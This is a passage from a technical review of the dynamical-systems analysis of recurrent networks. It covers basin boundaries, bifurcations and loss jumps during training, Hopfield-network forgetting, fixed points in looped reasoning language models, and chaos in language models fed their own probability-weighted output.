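The circles at r = 1 and r = 3 are attracting limit cycles, and the unstable cycle at r = 2 separates their basins. The learned function was zero at r = 2, as it should be.

The largest trained network they tested has 64 units and stores one bit. They could not plot a boundary in 64 dimensions, so they drew random curves between the two memories, each of which must cross the boundary. They located the crossings by simulating the network from 100 points along each curve, and the zeros of ψ closely matched them. Training ψ for this network took about five minutes on a computer with four graphics cards.

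They then looked for the smallest push that would switch the memory, by minimizing

|ψ(x)| + γ|x − x₀|²,

where x₀ is the current state, x is the state after the push, and γ sets how strongly to penalize large pushes. The push they found was smaller than one aimed directly at the other memory, and also smaller than any push to a crossing point on the random curves. It may not be the smallest possible, though, since the minimization can end at a local minimum. A push to where ψ is zero also only brings the state to the estimated boundary, and the network must go slightly beyond the real one to switch.

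Dabholkar and Barak do not guarantee that the learned boundary is close to the true one, even when the error in the equation is small. Their 64-unit network has only two memories, while the 1,000-unit network that stores three bits has eight, with many boundaries between them. However, one can test the prediction for any particular push by simulating the full network from states just before and just beyond the learned boundary.

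## Sudden changes of behavior during training

A network's attractors and basin boundaries belong to one set of weights, and training changes the weights thousands of times. Each change relies on a linear approximation of its own. The gradient of the loss L, the measure of error that training reduces, predicts what happens when the weights θ change by a small amount δ:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · δ.

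Gradient descent changes the parameters by a step δ that should lower the loss, according to a local linear approximation. This prediction can fail badly if the step crosses a bifurcation, because the network's state may then settle at a different attractor.

Training can suddenly change the behavior of the one-neuron network. Suppose the neuron receives a constant input of 0.5 and starts at −1.915, and its weight w is trained to make it come to rest at −0.5. The loss is the squared distance between the resting state and −0.5. At w = 2 the neuron rests at −1.104, so the loss is 0.364, and the gradient is 3.39. A linear estimate from this gradient gives a loss of 0.229 at w = 1.96, close to the actual loss of 0.202. At w = 1.95 the estimate is 0.195, but the low resting state disappears in a fold bifurcation at w ≈ 1.953, so the neuron moves to 2.42 and the loss jumps to 8.5.

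No weight would solve this task. With an input of 0.5, the neuron's stable resting states all lie below about −0.86 or above 0, so the neuron cannot settle at −0.5.

According to Eisenmann and colleagues, Doya showed in 1992 that folds can occur while training a single-unit network, and that they can make the loss jump or the target unreachable. In 2013, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio discussed a similar link between bifurcations and steep cliffs in the loss of recurrent networks. But training can't simply avoid bifurcations. As Essex and colleagues recount, Pineda had argued in 1988 that a network with one attractor must go through bifurcations before it can store different patterns at different attractors.

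### Gradients that explode or vanish

For networks of the form z(t+1) = Az(t) + W max(0, z(t)) + h, Eisenmann and colleagues prove two theorems about the gradient at a bifurcation. The first concerns degenerate transcritical bifurcations, in which a fixed point or cycle moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1. If the fixed point or cycle was stable, the gradient tends to infinity for every starting state in its basin.

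A small change in one weight during training can abruptly change a network's behavior. For example, a single unit that follows z(t+1) = az(t) + 1 for positive z has a fixed point at 1/(1 − a), whose derivative with respect to a is 1/(1 − a)². At a = 0.9, the fixed point is 10 and the derivative is 100. At a = 0.99, they are 100 and 10,000. Once a reaches 1, there is no fixed point and the state grows without bound.

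The general proof differentiates the fixed-point equation z* = F(z*, θ) with respect to a weight θ. This gives

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ,

where J is the Jacobian at the fixed point and I is the identity matrix. As an eigenvalue of J approaches 1, I − J gets closer to having no inverse, and the derivative grows without limit. For a cycle, J is the product of the Jacobians along it. Other trajectories in the basin converge to the fixed point or cycle, so their derivatives approach the same value.

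The infinite gradient applies to a network that has had time to settle. If the single unit starts at 0 and has a = 1, its derivative after 100 steps is 4,950, which is large enough to disrupt training but still finite.

The second theorem concerns border-collision bifurcations, in which a fixed point, or one point of a cycle, reaches the border where a ReLU switches on or off. The fixed point or cycle may then change type, or meet another fixed point or cycle and vanish with it. Eisenmann and colleagues state that the loss gradient tends to zero at such a bifurcation. They argue that a weight multiplies a unit's activity, and the unit at the border has zero activity, so changing the weight has no immediate effect.

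This argument does not cover every parameter. The alternating network, which multiplies negative states by 0.25 and positive states by −2.8, is a counterexample if an adjustable bias h replaces its constant input of 1. When h is negative, the state rests at h/0.75. As h rises to 0, the resting state reaches the border, and for positive h the network alternates instead. Near the border, the resting state's derivative with respect to the slope 0.25 tends to zero, but its derivative with respect to h stays at 1.33. The theorem therefore holds for weights that carry the border unit's activity, but not for biases or some other weights.

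The loss need not jump in this example, because the alternation starts at size zero and grows in proportion to h. A border collision that destroys an attractor can make the loss jump, and a vanishing gradient would not signal the jump in advance.

### Loss cliffs and a way around some of them

Eisenmann and colleagues compared the loss with the bifurcations directly in a small network trained to reproduce a 16-step cycle. They let only two parameters vary, so that they could map the loss, and used SCYFI to compute where fixed points and cycles appear, disappear or change stability. These bifurcation curves closely matched the cliffs in the loss. In two training runs, the loss and the gradient jumped as soon as the parameters crossed one of the curves.

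"Bifurcations and Loss Jumps in RNN Training" also examines the training of a six-variable network that reproduces the voltage of a rodent neuron. The network has 272 parameters, too many to map its full parameter space, so the analysis used SCYFI to find the fixed points and cycles at successive epochs around a large jump in the loss. Shortly before the jump, the network already imitated the neuron well. Then a degenerate transcritical bifurcation made its state diverge toward minus infinity, and the network lost what it had learned. This is good evidence about that jump because SCYFI doesn't use the loss. The loss curve had several other steep jumps, but the detailed analysis covers only one stretch of it.

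Generalized teacher forcing, a training method that Hess and colleagues introduced in 2023, can prevent this kind of bifurcation during training. At each step, it replaces the network's state z with a mixture of z and a state z̄ inferred from the data:

(1 − α)z + αz̄.

This multiplies every Jacobian by 1 − α. The sum of the norms of A and W, r, is an upper bound on how much one step can amplify a disturbance. If r is greater than 1, any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 keeps all eigenvalues below 1 in magnitude, so no degenerate transcritical bifurcation can occur. For r = 1.25, this range is 0.2 to 1.

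Eisenmann and colleagues tried the method on a ten-variable network that had to learn a cycle. Without forcing, the loss had several sharp jumps, even though they limited the size of the gradient. With forcing at α = 0.1, the loss fell smoothly and ended much lower.

The proof applies to the network only while teacher forcing corrects its state with data. When α is 0.1, a single unit with a = 1 has an effective slope of 0.9 during training, but its slope returns to 1 once the forcing ends. The loss can therefore be smooth under teacher forcing even if the freely running network, which is the one an analyst explains, went through bifurcations.

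### Why studies of the link disagree

Other researchers have reached different conclusions. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance, while Rehmer and Kroll (2022) observed large gradients at bifurcation boundaries and concluded that bifurcations can cause problems for training.

The two findings concern different quantities, so both can be correct. A large gradient at a boundary means that the loss there is sensitive to the weights. Performance jumps only if a training step crosses the boundary and changes an attractor that affects the network's output during the task. Many bifurcations happen in parts of the state space that the network never reaches while performing the task.

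A trial can also be too short for a bifurcation to change the loss suddenly, because the state lingers near where the lost attractor used to be. If each trial of the one-neuron network lasted only 30 units of time, the loss would change smoothly through the fold bifurcation that removes the low memory.

How researchers detect bifurcations also matters. Essex and colleagues note that Ribeiro and colleagues compared the number or type of attractors between training epochs without clearly identifying the bifurcations in between. They object more strongly to a 2024 workshop paper by Haputhanthri and colleagues, which used sudden changes in the loss to detect bifurcations. That method cannot test whether bifurcations cause such changes, because it relies on the assumption that they do.

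### Abrupt learning without a bifurcation

A sudden improvement can also occur when no fixed point appears or vanishes. Dinc and colleagues show this with their one-variable model of a ghost, which has to switch its output from 0 to 1 halfway through a trial of length 2T. As before, r measures how far the model is past the fold. If the output switches sharply when the state escapes, the loss is

|T − π/(2√r)|,

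the difference between the actual and required switching times. It is zero at r* = π²/(4T²).

Training started with r at ten times r*, where the output switches too early. The gradient there is about 32 times smaller than just above r*, so the loss barely changed at first, then fell abruptly after around 1,500 updates. Throughout the run, r stayed positive, so the model never crossed the fold at r = 0.

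Training can also fail before it reaches the fold. If r drops below r*/4, the state escapes only after the trial has ended, so the output stays at 0. The loss then no longer depends on r, and the gradient is zero. A single update from just above r* can overshoot this far if the learning rate is at least 3π⁴/(32T⁵). Doubling the delay makes this threshold 32 times smaller.

Dinc and colleagues found the same two outcomes in a 100-unit network whose recurrent weights allowed it only one internal variable. With a low learning rate, the loss dropped suddenly and the network formed a ghost. With a higher learning rate, training crossed the fold, a pair of fixed points appeared, and the gradient fell almost to zero, after which the network never recovered. For larger networks, they recommend letting training change more independent directions of the weight matrix and making the output less confident.

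### When one part of a task gets worse

Bifurcations can limit what a network learns from an update, in addition to affecting the size of the gradient. In *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) study how every state in a batch of runs depends on every weight. Near a bifurcation, disturbances in one direction decay very slowly, so the effects of a weight change add up over time. One pattern of change can then dominate, and nearly everything the network learns from an update has to follow it.

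Suppose a network is learning several subtasks at once. Let aₘ measure how strongly the error on subtask m depends on the dominant pattern, and let a be the sum of aₘ over all subtasks. The loss on subtask m changes at a rate proportional to −aₘa. If there are two subtasks, with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = −1, then a = 2, so the total loss falls even though the second subtask's loss rises a third as fast as the first's falls.

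Hazelden and Shea-Brown trained a network to reach one of two fixed points from some starting states and a stable oscillation from others. At around step 8,800, the loss for the fixed points dropped abruptly while the loss for the oscillation rose, and the network took far longer to learn the oscillation. Their formula correctly predicted the direction of most of the main changes, though it failed at some events where other patterns also mattered. The large jumps in the loss disappeared when they rescaled the three most amplified directions at each update, but not when they rescaled only one direction.

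A jump in the loss or a gradient dominated by one pattern can result from a bifurcation or from changes in a slow manifold, so neither proves that a bifurcation occurred. Identifying a bifurcation requires tracking the network's fixed points as its weights change.

### A Hopfield network that learned and forgot

Essex and colleagues followed the fixed points of an 81-neuron Hopfield network, a classic model that stores patterns as attractors. Its weights followed a Hebbian rule rather than a gradient. The rule strengthens the connection between two neurons when their activities have the same sign and weakens it when the signs differ. The network repeatedly received six random patterns, for 12 units of time each, until time 6,000.

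The network's weights kept changing, so its fixed points were located with the weights frozen at a given training time and the input switched off. Training time could then serve as the parameter in an ordinary bifurcation analysis. Because the network treats positive and negative states symmetrically, folds always came in pairs.

| Training time | Bifurcation | Effect on attractors |
|---|---|---|
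| 6.5 | Pitchfork | The one at the origin gives way to two |
| 22.88 | One pair of folds | Two appear, for a total of four |
| About 35.9 | Two pairs of folds | Four appear, for a total of eight |
| About 509 | One pair of folds | Two disappear |
| About 522.4 | One pair of folds | Two appear |

The network both gained and lost memories during training. At time 200, simulations from more than 1,000 starting states found only two attractors, so the network had probably lost most of its first eight. By time 500 it had a separate memory of the fifth pattern, but by time 2,000 that memory was gone. At the end of training it had eight attractors. Five represented the six patterns, with two patterns sharing one, and three matched no pattern. When Essex and colleagues repeated the training with six other random patterns, each pattern got its own attractor.

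They mapped the final basins on two-dimensional slices through the 81-dimensional state space. The largest basins on these slices belonged to the two attractors from the original pitchfork, perhaps because the slices passed close to the origin, where those attractors had formed. Each of four more slices passed through a saddle with one unstable direction. Each saddle lay on a boundary between basins, as expected if its stable manifold forms that boundary.

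At time 6,000, training switched to a new set of patterns. About 65 units later, before the network had seen the whole new set once, a pair of folds destroyed one of the old memories and one of the attractors that matched no pattern. Machine-learning researchers call the loss of old memories after a change of task catastrophic forgetting. Here it happened in the same way as the loss at time 509, when the task had not changed.

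Essex and colleagues propose that the network forgets a memory when its weights cross back over the bifurcation surface that they crossed when the memory formed. They demonstrate this in a three-neuron network, whose three weights they could plot. Its weights crossed a pitchfork surface at about time 48, which created two attractors, crossed back at about 52, which removed them, and crossed again at about 79. In the 81-neuron network, which has 3,240 weights, they computed a slice of the surface at only one crossing. The folds that destroyed this network's memories are well documented, but the return across the same surface is an inference, because an attractor that appears together with one saddle may later vanish with another.

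### From one checkpoint to the next

Researchers usually analyze a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights from one moment in training. Such an analysis can quickly go out of date. In the Hopfield network, two attractors existed at time 508.9 but not at 509.0, although the learning rule could not have changed any weight by more than 0.0007 in between.

The Jacobian's eigenvalues at a fixed point can help predict some sudden changes. The formula for dz*/dθ predicts how far a fixed point will move when the weights change slightly, but it becomes unreliable as an eigenvalue approaches 1 (or zero, in continuous time). In the Hopfield network, the largest eigenvalues at the two attractors approached zero before the attractors vanished. But the eigenvalues at existing fixed points don't indicate when a fold will create new attractors elsewhere, as one did at time 22.88.

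Changes in the loss don't reliably show whether fixed points have appeared or vanished. The loss fell abruptly in the ghost model although no fixed point had appeared or vanished, so an explanation based on the ghost would have remained valid. In the one-neuron network with short trials, a memory could disappear while the loss would change only smoothly.

An analyst who wants to apply an explanation to the next checkpoint has to search for attractors again, starting from both the old fixed points and fresh states. Continuation along a straight line between the two sets of weights can help match old fixed points to new ones, but it does not reconstruct what happened during training, because the weights may have taken another path and crossed different bifurcations.

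## Fixed-point accounts of models that reason by repeating a block

Most language models are transformers, which pass a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. A looped model instead runs one block of layers over and over, so it can compute for longer without having more weights. The block acts as a recurrent network whose time steps are the repetitions:

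z(t+1) = F(z(t), e),

where z is the internal state and e is the encoded input. After a set number of repetitions, or once the state stops changing, an output layer turns z into an answer.

If the state converges, one can describe the computation as a search for a fixed point z* = F(z*, e) that depends on the input. The input usually stays the same while the block repeats, so the analyst doesn't have to hold constant something that actually changes. The description also suggests that a looped model could spend extra repetitions on a hard problem without losing its answer, because a state at an attractor stays there.

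### Which looped language models settle

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four models for 128 repetitions on 256 grade-school math problems. At each repetition, they measured how far the state was from its value at the last repetition.

| Model | Layers in the block | Usual repetitions in training | Receives the input at every repetition | Result |
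|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 32 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Parcae | 6 | 8 | Yes | Settles quickly |
| Ouro | 24 | 4 | No | Keeps drifting |

To find out why Ouro differs, Blayney and colleagues tested untrained 12-layer models with random weights. Every design was unstable without the repeated input. Adding it stabilized most of them, but not the one that normalizes (rescales) its vectors as Ouro does. In one unstable design, the state's direction barely changed between repetitions while its length kept growing, so measuring only angles would have made the state appear to converge.

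A model that has settled still changes its state within each repetition. Suppose the block has two layers, the first computing 0.5x + 3 and the second subtracting 2. A state of 2 becomes 4 after the first layer and returns to 2 after the second. So 2 is a fixed point of the whole block, and 4 is a fixed point of the same block started at the second layer. Blayney and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of layers. In the three models that settled, the state after each layer approached its own fixed point, so the state came to follow the same closed path in every repetition. The Jacobian of a full repetition has the same nonzero eigenvalues whichever layer comes first, so either all of these fixed points pass the eigenvalue test for stability or none do.

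Blayney and colleagues also looked for tokens whose states never settle. In Huginn, about 0.02% of tokens failed to settle without a system prompt (general instructions placed before the question), and 0.14% failed to settle with a long one. With the long prompt, 2.8% of questions contained at least one such token. But their test counts a token as settled if its state stays within about 18 degrees of its final direction for 90% of the repetitions, so a state that circled forever on a small path would count as settled.

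### The linear part is not the linearization

Blayney and colleagues partly explain the effect of the repeated input by splitting the update into a linear part Az(t), an input term and a nonlinear remainder. In three retrofitted models, the largest absolute eigenvalue of A was between 0.45 and 0.52. Such values are encouraging, but dropping the remainder is not the same as linearizing at a fixed point, because the remainder has a derivative too. For example, in

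z(t+1) = 0.9z(t) + 0.5 tanh(z(t)),

the linear part has eigenvalue 0.9, but the full derivative at 0 is 1.4. The state therefore moves away from 0 and settles near 5 or −5.

In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, Buehlmaier (2026) studied small models similar to Parcae, in which the linear part always shrinks the state. This keeps the state bounded and guarantees that a fixed point exists. But a minority of randomly initialized models had not settled after 20,000 repetitions.

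### Three requirements for a useful fixed point

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, argues that a looped model can run for any number of repetitions without losing its answer only if it meets three requirements:

- Its fixed points attract nearby states.
- Its fixed points depend on the input. A model that settles at the same state for every input is stable but useless.
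- The weights that give it these two properties form a broad region. In a narrow sliver, a small change during training could make the model unstable.

A model can fail the second requirement if its input only sets the starting state. The update rule and its fixed points are then the same for every input. Labovich proves that these points are isolated for almost all weights, so the input can only select one from a fixed list. The one-neuron network with two memories, for instance, could give only two answers. A longer list might be enough for some tasks, but the selection is hard to learn because the effect of a small change in the starting state shrinks exponentially as the state converges, and the training signal shrinks with it.

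If the model receives the input at every repetition, the fixed point can vary smoothly with it:

dz*/de = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂e,

where J is the Jacobian at the fixed point. This has the same form as the formula for how a fixed point moves when a weight changes. Labovich trained small transformers to compute running sums over strings of 32 bits and tested them on strings of 512. Models without the repeated input scored 0% in every configuration, while the best models with it solved the task almost perfectly.

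The third requirement depends on where the input enters the block. In a one-variable version, suppose mixing in the input scales the old state by g, and the layer's own update has slope h. If the layer adds its update to the mixed state, the eigenvalue is (1 + h)g. If it adds its update to the old state, the eigenvalue is 1 + hg. For g = 0.2, the first design is stable when h is between −6 and 4, and the second when h is between −10 and 0. A layer that does very little, with h close to 0, is well inside the first range but at the edge of the second.

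In Labovich's Sudoku experiments, models of the second kind that normalized only inside the layer never reached a fixed point, while some models of the first kind did. Normalizing the whole state after each update made both designs more stable. The best models with this normalization beat the best ones without it by 13 percentage points on Sudoku and 4.5 on chess.

Labovich describes the three requirements as necessary but not sufficient. Local attraction doesn't guarantee that the state will reach the fixed point, or that the answer there is correct. For example, the loop z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + e settles at 2e, which is always right if the task is to double e, but right only when e is 0 or 2 if the task is to square e. The Jacobian's eigenvalue is 0.5 for every input in both tasks, so it can't be used to tell whether the answer is correct.

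### Attractors with wrong answers

Trained models sometimes settle on wrong answers. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) solves 55% of the puzzles in a set of very hard Sudokus. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, Ren and Liu (2026) tracked its state across repetitions. In some failures the state wandered, but in others it converged to a fixed point whose grid still contained errors. Ren and Liu interpret these points as local minima in the number of broken Sudoku rules. They raised accuracy to 96.9% by adding easier puzzles to the training data and combining attempts that used altered inputs and different versions of the model. This fits their view that many failures came from landing in the wrong basin.

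HRM can also reach a correct answer that is not a fixed point. When Ren and Liu gave it puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it often found the solution and then changed it, keeping its answer stable on only about 75% of them. Its training method relied on the state no longer changing once the answer was right, but the training data contained no nearly finished puzzles, and adding some removed the problem.

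Another model, the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), stops when its state converges. Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, report that it stopped on every puzzle in the same Sudoku collection, but 8.9% of its answers were wrong. Some of these errors may come from slow points rather than fixed points, because FPRM reduces its step size when its state oscillates.

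### An accurate prediction in a Continuous Thought Machine

Within a basin, the Jacobian can predict convergence well. For example, Hannagan computed the Jacobian at each fixed point of the Continuous Thought Machine, the image classifier whose fixed point moves at every step. The Jacobian's spectral radius (the largest absolute eigenvalue) had a median of 0.15 and never exceeded 0.95.

Hannagan then compared these Jacobians with the working network. Over 1,536 combinations of image and step, one update reduced the distance to that step's fixed point to a median of 0.11 times its previous value, close to the median spectral radius of 0.14 at the same fixed points. The two measures agreed less closely in individual cases, with a rank correlation of 0.66.

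The spectral radius may not predict the effect of a single step, because these Jacobians could stretch some small displacements about threefold before they decayed. Multiplying the Jacobian by the state's actual displacement is a more direct test, and it predicted that one step would multiply the displacement's length by a median factor of 0.10. In this test, the state was typically about as far from the fixed point as the fixed point moves in one step. The linear approximation was therefore accurate at the distances that matter in the working network, not only at tiny ones.

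However, the fixed points alone do not explain the classification, because accuracy depends on the state continuing to change. The model reads its answer from a memory of which units were active together over all the steps so far. When Hannagan held the state still after the fourth step and let the memory keep accumulating, the model's confidence rose above its usual level, but its accuracy fell from 73% to 28%.

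### States that oscillate or rotate

Near a solution, FPRM's state often flips from one side of the fixed point to the other, while HRM's state spirals around it. Park and Rusch show how such a motion can delay everything else. Consider two variables:

u(t+1) = −0.95u(t)

v(t+1) = 0.5v(t) + u(t).

On its own, v would halve at every step and fall below 10⁻¹⁴ after 50 steps. But if u starts at 1, its slow oscillation keeps driving v, which is still about 0.05 from rest after 50 steps.

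To test this in the trained models, Park and Rusch used the Jacobian at a solution to find the slow oscillating direction. They took a state near the solution, halved or removed its component along that direction, and then ran the original nonlinear model. The Jacobian closely predicted how the rest of the state responded and how much sooner it settled. Removing the oscillation shortened FPRM's settling time by about a quarter. This is strong evidence for the local account because it predicted the effect of an intervention without using any quantities fitted to the outcome.

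The oscillation seems to help FPRM's state reach the solution. When Park and Rusch suppressed it before the answer had stabilized, performance got worse. Their linear analysis applies near the solution, so it doesn't show that the oscillation is useless earlier.

They also built a model, QRR, in which each token's state can rotate without affecting the answer. QRR stops when its state changes only by these rotations. On the Sudoku collection, it stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for FPRM, and only 0.1% of the answers it stopped at were wrong. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule. But an ordinary search for fixed points would miss a state that keeps rotating after the answer has stopped changing.

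### Running the loop longer than in training

Ouro, which does not reach a fixed point, loses accuracy when it repeats its block too many times. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that after eight repetitions Ouro's score on grade-school math problems was 20.47% below its peak. When they trained it with a varying number of repetitions and a penalty on the Jacobian's spectral radius, the drop shrank to 8.26% and the peak rose by 4.01%. Because they made both changes together, this comparison does not show how much the penalty contributed.

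Blayney and colleagues ran a more controlled test with small Parcae-style models. They replaced the linear part with a single number that sets how much of the old state each repetition keeps, and trained the models with at most 16 repetitions. When this number was 0.25, the models predicted text about equally well up to 128 repetitions. When it was 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond the trained range.

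Stability alone does not ensure that a looped model answers well. Yang and colleagues trained small looped models to add four-digit numbers. In models that normalized the state after each update, the state stayed bounded, but with more repetitions it settled at values that produced poor answers.

Buehlmaier found an even sharper separation between answer and attractor in a small model that had to copy information through several repetitions. Training made the model's fixed point more stable, but the model gave the right answer only within a few repetitions of the number used in training, and lost it as the state approached the fixed point. The Jacobian at the fixed point correctly describes where the state ends up, but the useful computation happens earlier. The intent-detection networks could also answer without settling.

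### A fold that sets the computing time

A looped model may also be slow to reach an answer because its state lingers near the ghost of a fixed point. *Dynamical phase selection controls compute scaling in looped transformers* (Kim, 2026) predicted these delays in small transformers. Jones (2026) cites Kim's analysis as the closest precedent for *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, a study of ordinary language models that receive their own output as input.

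Kim trained the transformers to decide whether a signal s was positive or negative, and sometimes removed the signal partway through so that they had to remember their decision. With no signal, a network of this kind can have one attractor for each decision. As s increases, the attractor for "negative" may disappear in a fold. Just past the fold, the state's position u along the slow direction follows

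u(t+1) = u(t) + gε + bu(t)²,

where ε is how far s is past the fold. The coefficient g measures how strongly the signal pushes the state, and b measures the curvature. Kim computed both from derivatives of the trained network at the fold. They predict a passage time of

τ ≈ π/(2√(gbε)),

the same formula as for escape from a ghost. At an equal distance before the fold, where the attractor still exists, its largest eigenvalue should be about 1 − 2√(gbε). If gb = 1 and ε = 0.0001, for instance, the passage takes about 157 repetitions and the eigenvalue is 0.98.

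The passage time multiplied by the eigenvalue's distance from 1 equals π for any g and b. In seven trained networks, Kim measured an average of 3.146 (standard deviation 0.017). This is a demanding test because the prediction has no adjustable quantities. The prediction also requires more than linearization, since b comes from second derivatives.

The same formula predicts how many problems remain unsolved after N repetitions. A problem needs more than N repetitions only if its ε is smaller than a value proportional to 1/N². If the problems are spread evenly over a range of ε that starts at the fold, doubling the number of repetitions leaves a quarter as many unsolved. Kim predicted that 1% would remain unsolved after ten times as many repetitions as the easiest problem needs, and measured between 0.7% and 1.1%.

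These predictions apply only to networks with a fold. Kim trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and all ten made every test decision correctly. Five had a fold, three had no second attractor to lose, and one kept both attractors throughout the range Kim examined.

In the tenth, a pair of complex eigenvalues reached absolute value 1 when s was 0.0386, which is the discrete-time counterpart of a Hopf bifurcation. The fixed point became unstable but did not disappear. The state kept moving in a bounded region nearby and left for the other decision only when s was about 0.05. The eigenvalues at the fixed point gave the value of s at which it became unstable, but not the value at which the decision changed.

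Kim also could not tell the two kinds of bifurcation apart by how much rotation the Jacobian contained before the signal increased, because some networks with a fold had more rotation than some without one. Kim therefore had to follow the fixed point as s changed.

Kim's networks had only 16 to 20 state variables. Jones found convergence and an oscillatory instability, but no chaos, in Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion weights. Kim proposes counting how many repetitions larger looped models take on each problem to test for the predicted pattern of delays.

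## A language model fed its own output

Ordinary language models don't repeat a block of layers, but they still form a loop, because each token a model produces becomes part of its next input. A small change inside the model is normally lost at this point unless it changes which token comes next. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposed feeding back an average of the likely next tokens instead, weighted by their probabilities. The loop's state can then vary continuously, so one can compute its derivatives, cycles and bifurcations. Jones did this in October 2026 for a simplified version of the loop, in released models with up to 72 billion weights.

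### The loop and its two parameters

Most of the detailed results come from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights. Jones gave it a short fixed prompt followed by one vector x, then repeated these steps:

1. The model computes a score for each of its 151,936 possible next tokens.
2. A formula called the softmax divides the scores by a temperature T and turns them into probabilities.
3. The program averages the tokens' embeddings, the vectors that represent them in the model's input, using these probabilities as weights.
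4. The average replaces x, in the same position after the same prompt.

In symbols, the next state is

F(x) = Σₜ pₜ(x)eₜ,

where pₜ is the probability of token t and eₜ is its embedding. The state consists of 896 numbers. The prompt stays the same and the old x is discarded, so each state depends only on the one before it.

Temperature controls how evenly the model spreads probability across tokens. If only two tokens compete and their scores differ by 1, the leading token gets 73% of the probability at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5, and almost all of it near T = 0.

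The other parameter is the strength of activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity without changing any weights. To build this vector, Jones averaged the internal vectors for eight philosophical sentences, subtracted the average for eight neutral ones, and scaled the result to the length of a typical internal vector. A strength of 0.07 adds a vector 7% of that length at every position, including those in the prompt.

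A reduced loop with only two tokens shows how temperature can cause a bifurcation. In Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, u is the difference between the two tokens' weights. If the model passes mixtures on linearly and favors neither token overall, then

u(t+1) = tanh(Lu(t)/(2T)),

where L measures how differently the two tokens affect the next choice. The derivative at the even mixture, u = 0, is L/(2T). For L = 4, the even mixture is stable at T = 3. At T = 1 it is unstable, and one token ends up with about 98% of the weight. This is the same pitchfork as in the one-neuron network.

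With L constant, this two-token loop can only settle into one state or, if L is negative, alternate between two, but the full loop can behave in many more ways.

### What the derivative contains

For models that use the same embeddings for input and output, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B, the Jacobian of the loop is

DF(x) = (1/T) Σ J(x).

Here J is the Jacobian of the transformer itself, which describes how its final internal vector responds to a small change in x. The matrix Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's next-token probabilities. It is large when several tokens with very different embeddings are likely, and close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability. In models with separate input and output vectors for each token, Σ is the covariance between the two.

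For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the factor Σ/T is p(1 − p)/T times the squared distance between their embeddings. If their scores differ by 1, p(1 − p)/T is 0.0005 at T = 0.1, 0.21 at T = 0.5, 0.20 at T = 1 and 0.025 at T = 10. Small disturbances therefore tend to grow most at intermediate temperatures. In four long sweeps without steering, Jones found chaos only between about T = 0.63 and T = 1.9.

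Cycles and chaos in Qwen2.5-0.5B depend on J as well as on competition between tokens. If the transformer passed x through unchanged, a quantity called the energy would fall at every step, and a loop with shared embeddings could not cycle or become chaotic.

To find out how steering makes disturbances grow faster, Jones recalculated their growth along recorded chaotic trajectories, taking only one factor at a time from the steered model. With only Σ/T from the steered model, disturbances grew about 2.2 times as much per step as without steering. With only J, they grew about 40% less than without steering. This suggests that steering acts mainly by changing which tokens compete. But these products of Jacobians were calculated along states that the fully steered model had visited, so they do not show what a model with only one steered factor would do.

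The Jacobian at a single step does not show whether the loop is chaotic. In every setting Jones examined on one map, periodic or chaotic, the average step stretched some direction. On one stable eight-step cycle, each step stretches some direction by a factor of 1.2 to 21, yet the eight steps together shrink every small disturbance by at least a third, because later steps squeeze the directions that earlier steps stretched.

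An upper bound on the growth rate, computed from single steps, had the same sign as the long-run Lyapunov exponent in only 13 of 24 sampled settings. Multiplying the Jacobians in blocks of 16 steps raised the number of matches to 22.

### Repeating text beside chaos

Jones mapped a 512 by 512 grid of settings, with steering strengths from 0.0625 to 0.0775 and temperatures a little below 1. Jones counted a setting as chaotic if nearby states separated at an average rate above 0.001 per step and the state did not repeat within 32 steps. By this test, 30% of the settings were chaotic. Some of this chaos was temporary, since 49 of the 192 chaotic settings that Jones ran for 100,000 steps settled into a cycle, after 600 to 97,500 steps. The other 143 did not settle in that time.

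In most of the remaining settings, the loop settled into repeating text, read by taking the most probable token at each step. One region produces "is it is it" endlessly. Another produces paragraphs containing only "The existence". At a temperature of about 0.70 and a steering strength of 0.0642, both are attractors, and the starting state determines which one appears. At a steering strength of 0.0652, the usual starting state leads to chaos, with paragraphs of "The question" and "The existence" in no fixed order.

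Between these two strengths, the three-step "The existence" loop (a blank line counts as one token) becomes a loop of 6 steps, then 12, 24 and more. The distance between successive doublings shrinks each time, by a factor that Jones measured as 4.6688 at the last stage. In simple one-variable maps with a smooth hump, this factor approaches Feigenbaum's constant, 4.6692.

The text can repeat even when the state does not, because the most probable token can stay the same while the probabilities change. In a scan with a different steering vector, 182 of 1,400 settings were chaotic, and in 65 of these the text repeated exactly for 2,000 steps.

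### Other models and other prompts

The wider survey covered 15 models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3 families, and Jones also tested a few others. Of the 14 models scanned on regular grids without steering, 11 were chaotic at some temperatures. With steering, 20.8% of the settings on a map of Llama-3.3-70B were chaotic. In Qwen2.5-72B, Jones confirmed only six chaotic settings out of 1,024. Size alone does not explain this difference, since Qwen2.5-14B was chaotic at more temperatures than Qwen2.5-7B on all eight test prompts. One model with 35 billion weights, of which only 3 billion are active at a time, showed no chaos where smaller models in its family did.

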